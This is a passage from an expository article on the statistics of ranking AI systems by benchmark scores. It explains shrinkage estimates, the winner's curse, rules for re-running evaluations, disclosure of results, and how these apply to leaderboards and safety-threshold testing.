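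Shrinkage toward the average can change how systems rank when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose comparable systems average 68%, with a typical spread of 3 points. System C scores 74% on 100 tasks, and system D scores 73% on 1,000. The standard error is 4.4 points for C and 1.4 for D, so shrinkage preserves 32% of C's distance from the average and 82% of D's. The adjusted scores are 69.9% for C and 72.1% for D, which puts D ahead.

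Efron and Morris found a larger reversal in a survey of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest raw rate had 29% more infections than expected for the ages of the people tested, but the standard error was 30 points. Shrinkage reduced its excess to 3.5% and moved it from first place to twelfth. The city ranked second had an excess of 21% with a standard error of only 4 points, so shrinkage only reduced it to 19%, and the city moved up to first place.

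On a leaderboard that mixes scores from 50 tasks with scores from 500, the systems tested on fewer tasks are more likely to appear at the top or bottom because their scores vary more. Sorting by adjusted scores would correct this, but would usually change the order little if every system attempted the same tasks.

### Objections to adjusted scores

A common objection is that the evaluator chooses the reference group. Brennan points out that an examinee has a regressed score for each subgroup they belong to. An AI system could be grouped with other models from its developer, models of its size, or all models released in the same year.

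The choice can even make the expected gap larger than the observed one. Suppose A leads its predecessor B by 1.2 points, and earlier successors in that family gained 2 points on average, with a typical spread of 1 point. The expected gap is then 2 + 0.25 × (1.2 − 2), or 1.8 points.

The James–Stein theorem doesn't determine which group to use. Morris and Lysy note in *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models* (2012) that the improvement holds for shrinkage toward any constant set of values. But a poor target makes the improvement tiny. With 18 systems whose true averages lie one standard error from their targets, the theorem guarantees a reduction of at least 42% in the expected total squared error. If they lie five standard errors away, the guaranteed reduction falls to 3%.

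An evaluator can answer much of this objection by naming the reference group before seeing the scores and also showing the result for a reasonable alternative. The choice is still subjective, but readers can see how much it changes the result. If the expected gap is 0.3 points with one defensible group and 1.8 with another, the report should give both.

Another objection is that shrinkage underrates a system that really is better than its predecessors. Suppose older systems average 60%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and a new one has a long-run average of 80%. With a standard error of 2 points, its adjusted score will average about 77.2%, 2.8 points too low. Berman and colleagues warn of the same problem in experiments where one treatment is far better than the rest. An evaluator can limit the adjustment, as Efron and Morris did, or shrink toward the trend across successive releases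 instead of the average of old systems.

The problem is more serious in safety testing, where the new model may be the most dangerous one yet. In the practice-network example, shrinkage toward a weaker group lowered a score of 52% to 49.6%, just under the limit. A safety team shouldn't clear a model just because its predecessors were weaker. It should publish the raw count and the estimated chance that the model is over the limit, then apply the guard band it chose beforehand.

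Adjusted scores are also harder to check and combine. Anyone can confirm that A solved 356 of 500 tasks, but an adjusted score depends on the other systems in the group and can change when one is added. Suppose two teams each test A and B on a separate set of 500 tasks, and each finds a gap of 1.2 points. If both publish only the adjusted gap of 0.3, a reader who averages their results will also get 0.3. Averaging the raw gaps before adjusting would halve the noise variance and give an expected gap of about 0.5. Evaluators should therefore report adjusted scores beside the raw ones, as Xu and colleagues recommend, and never in place of them.

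### When each correction suits

Berman and colleagues compared corrections for the winner's curse in simulated experiments, and none was best in every setting. Most of their simulations had two treatments and 20 to 100 participants, with 20,000 repetitions of each setting. Others imitated tests on Optimizely, a platform companies use to compare versions of a web page, and had 2 to 10 versions and 5,700 visitors.

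They distinguish three things a decision-maker might want: an accurate forecast for the chosen winner, an accurate figure for whichever option is truly best, and the smallest possible loss from choosing the wrong option, which they call regret. The table summarizes their main recommendations, with "systems" in place of treatments.

| Aim | Systems equal or close | One system clearly ahead |
|---|---|---|
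| Forecast the winner's score without bias | Choose on half the data and score on the other half, then swap and average | Raw score |
| Keep the typical error small | Shrinkage or a correction from repeated redrawing, depending on the case | Raw score |
| Give a reliable interval | For ties, choose on one half and score on the other; for moderate gaps, use an interval designed for selected winners | Ordinary interval |
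| Choose the best system | Highest raw score | Highest raw score |

In the simulations, a large difference meant a true gap of roughly two to four standard errors. A's observed lead over B is 0.7 standard errors, so the column for close systems fits better. A ten-point lead on 500 tasks would usually need no correction.

The highest raw score is the best guide for choosing a system because it uses all the data. If A's true lead is 1.2 points, choosing on 500 tasks picks the wrong system 24% of the time, and choosing on only half of them picks it 31% of the time. The expected loss rises from 0.29 points to 0.37. Someone who only needs to pick a system can ignore the corrections, at least when the scores are equally noisy, but they are necessary for promising customers a certain success rate.

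When a leaderboard swaps the halves and averages the results, one half may select system A and the other system B if the two are close. The published average then combines a score for A with a score for B. It shows how well the selection procedure works, which is useful to a company that will repeat the procedure but less useful to a reader who wants A's score.

These recommendations come from experiments in which each participant saw one treatment, whereas AI systems usually attempt the same tasks. Xu and colleagues kept the shared tasks in their simulation of SWE-bench Verified, and they report that their correction generally performed well against ordinary redrawing, shrinkage and a correction based on splitting the tasks. They were testing their own method, though. For second and third place, it removed most of the bias but reduced the typical error by only about 0.1 points.

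### Re-runs under a fixed rule

A fresh run on new tasks is the most direct remedy, since the luck that put a system on top the first time doesn't affect the new score. This works only if the evaluator sets the rule for re-runs before seeing any results. Suppose A and B are equally good, and A's developer re-runs the comparison on new tasks only if A loses, then publishes only the second result. A will appear ahead 75% of the time, and the published gap will favor it by 0.7 points on average. If the developer averages the two runs instead, A will still appear ahead about 63% of the time, and the published gap will favor it by 0.3 points on average.

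Checking only the good results is unfair in the other direction. In the earlier illustration, ten systems each had a long-run average of 75%, and the top two scores were on average 3.0 and 1.9 points too high. If the leaderboard's operator re-runs only the winner, the winner's score should fall to about 75%, and the runner-up takes first place with its inflated 76.9%.

With 500 tasks, a fair rule might require every system within five points of the leader to be re-run on the same new tasks. For a safety threshold, a model that scores just under the limit should get the same re-run as one that scores just over it. The rule should also fix the number of tasks, define the technical failures that justify repeating an attempt, and specify what happens if the second result is also narrow, so that a disappointed developer has less room to argue for a third run.

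The new score should replace the first as the headline result, because averaging the two keeps part of the winner's curse. If the highest of ten scores is 3.0 points too high, averaging it with a fresh run of the same size gives a result that is still 1.5 points too high. If the fresh run has four times as many tasks and is weighted by its size, the average is still 0.6 points too high.

The fresh score makes a better headline than the average, even though the average has less random error. If the systems are equally good and their noise is independent, the average also has a smaller typical squared error until about a dozen systems are being compared. But its bias tends to benefit the developer who tried the most variants, whereas random error doesn't systematically benefit anyone.

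Pooling both runs is still the better way to decide which of two systems is stronger if the evaluator named both systems in advance and committed to the second run whatever the first showed. In the invented re-run, A solved 347 new tasks and B solved 351. Over all 1,000 tasks, A leads by 703 to 701, or 0.2 points, but the 95% interval runs from B ahead by 2.2 points to A ahead by 2.6, so the order remains unresolved. The evaluator can publish the fresh scores as the headline and the pooled gap as the evidence about which system is better.

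### What to disclose

Readers can judge a narrow result for themselves if the report states:

- the number of tasks, and how many times each system attempted each one
- how many versions, prompts and settings the developer tried, including unpublished ones
- the rule that selected the published result, and whether anyone changed it after seeing scores
- whether any re-run drew new outputs, new grades, a new computing environment or new tasks
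- the gap with its 95% interval, and the number of tasks that only one of the systems solved
- the reference group and assumed spread behind any adjusted score

An evaluator could report the comparison of A and B like this: "A solved 356 of 500 tasks and B solved 350, in one run each, so A leads by 1.2 percentage points (95% interval −2.2 to 4.6). A solved 40 tasks that B missed, and B solved 34 that A missed. Each developer tried one version with one prompt. These results do not settle which is better at the tasks, and no one has re-run the test."

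Some organizations already publish part of this information. SWE-bench releases task-level results for its leaderboard entries, so anyone can calculate a confidence interval for the difference between two entries' scores. These results don't show how much scores vary between runs or how many attempts were behind a submission. LMArena publishes margins of error for its ratings, but its "provisional" label has a cutoff of 10 models, so a developer could test eight and publish the highest-scoring one without that label, even if its lead was partly luck.

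Safety reports also vary in what they disclose. AISI gave both the number of attempts and the number of successes for Claude Mythos Preview, so readers can work out how uncertain the success rate is. OpenAI stated in its system card for ChatGPT agent that the High biology rating was a precaution, so readers know the rating doesn't mean that testing showed the model had crossed a threshold.
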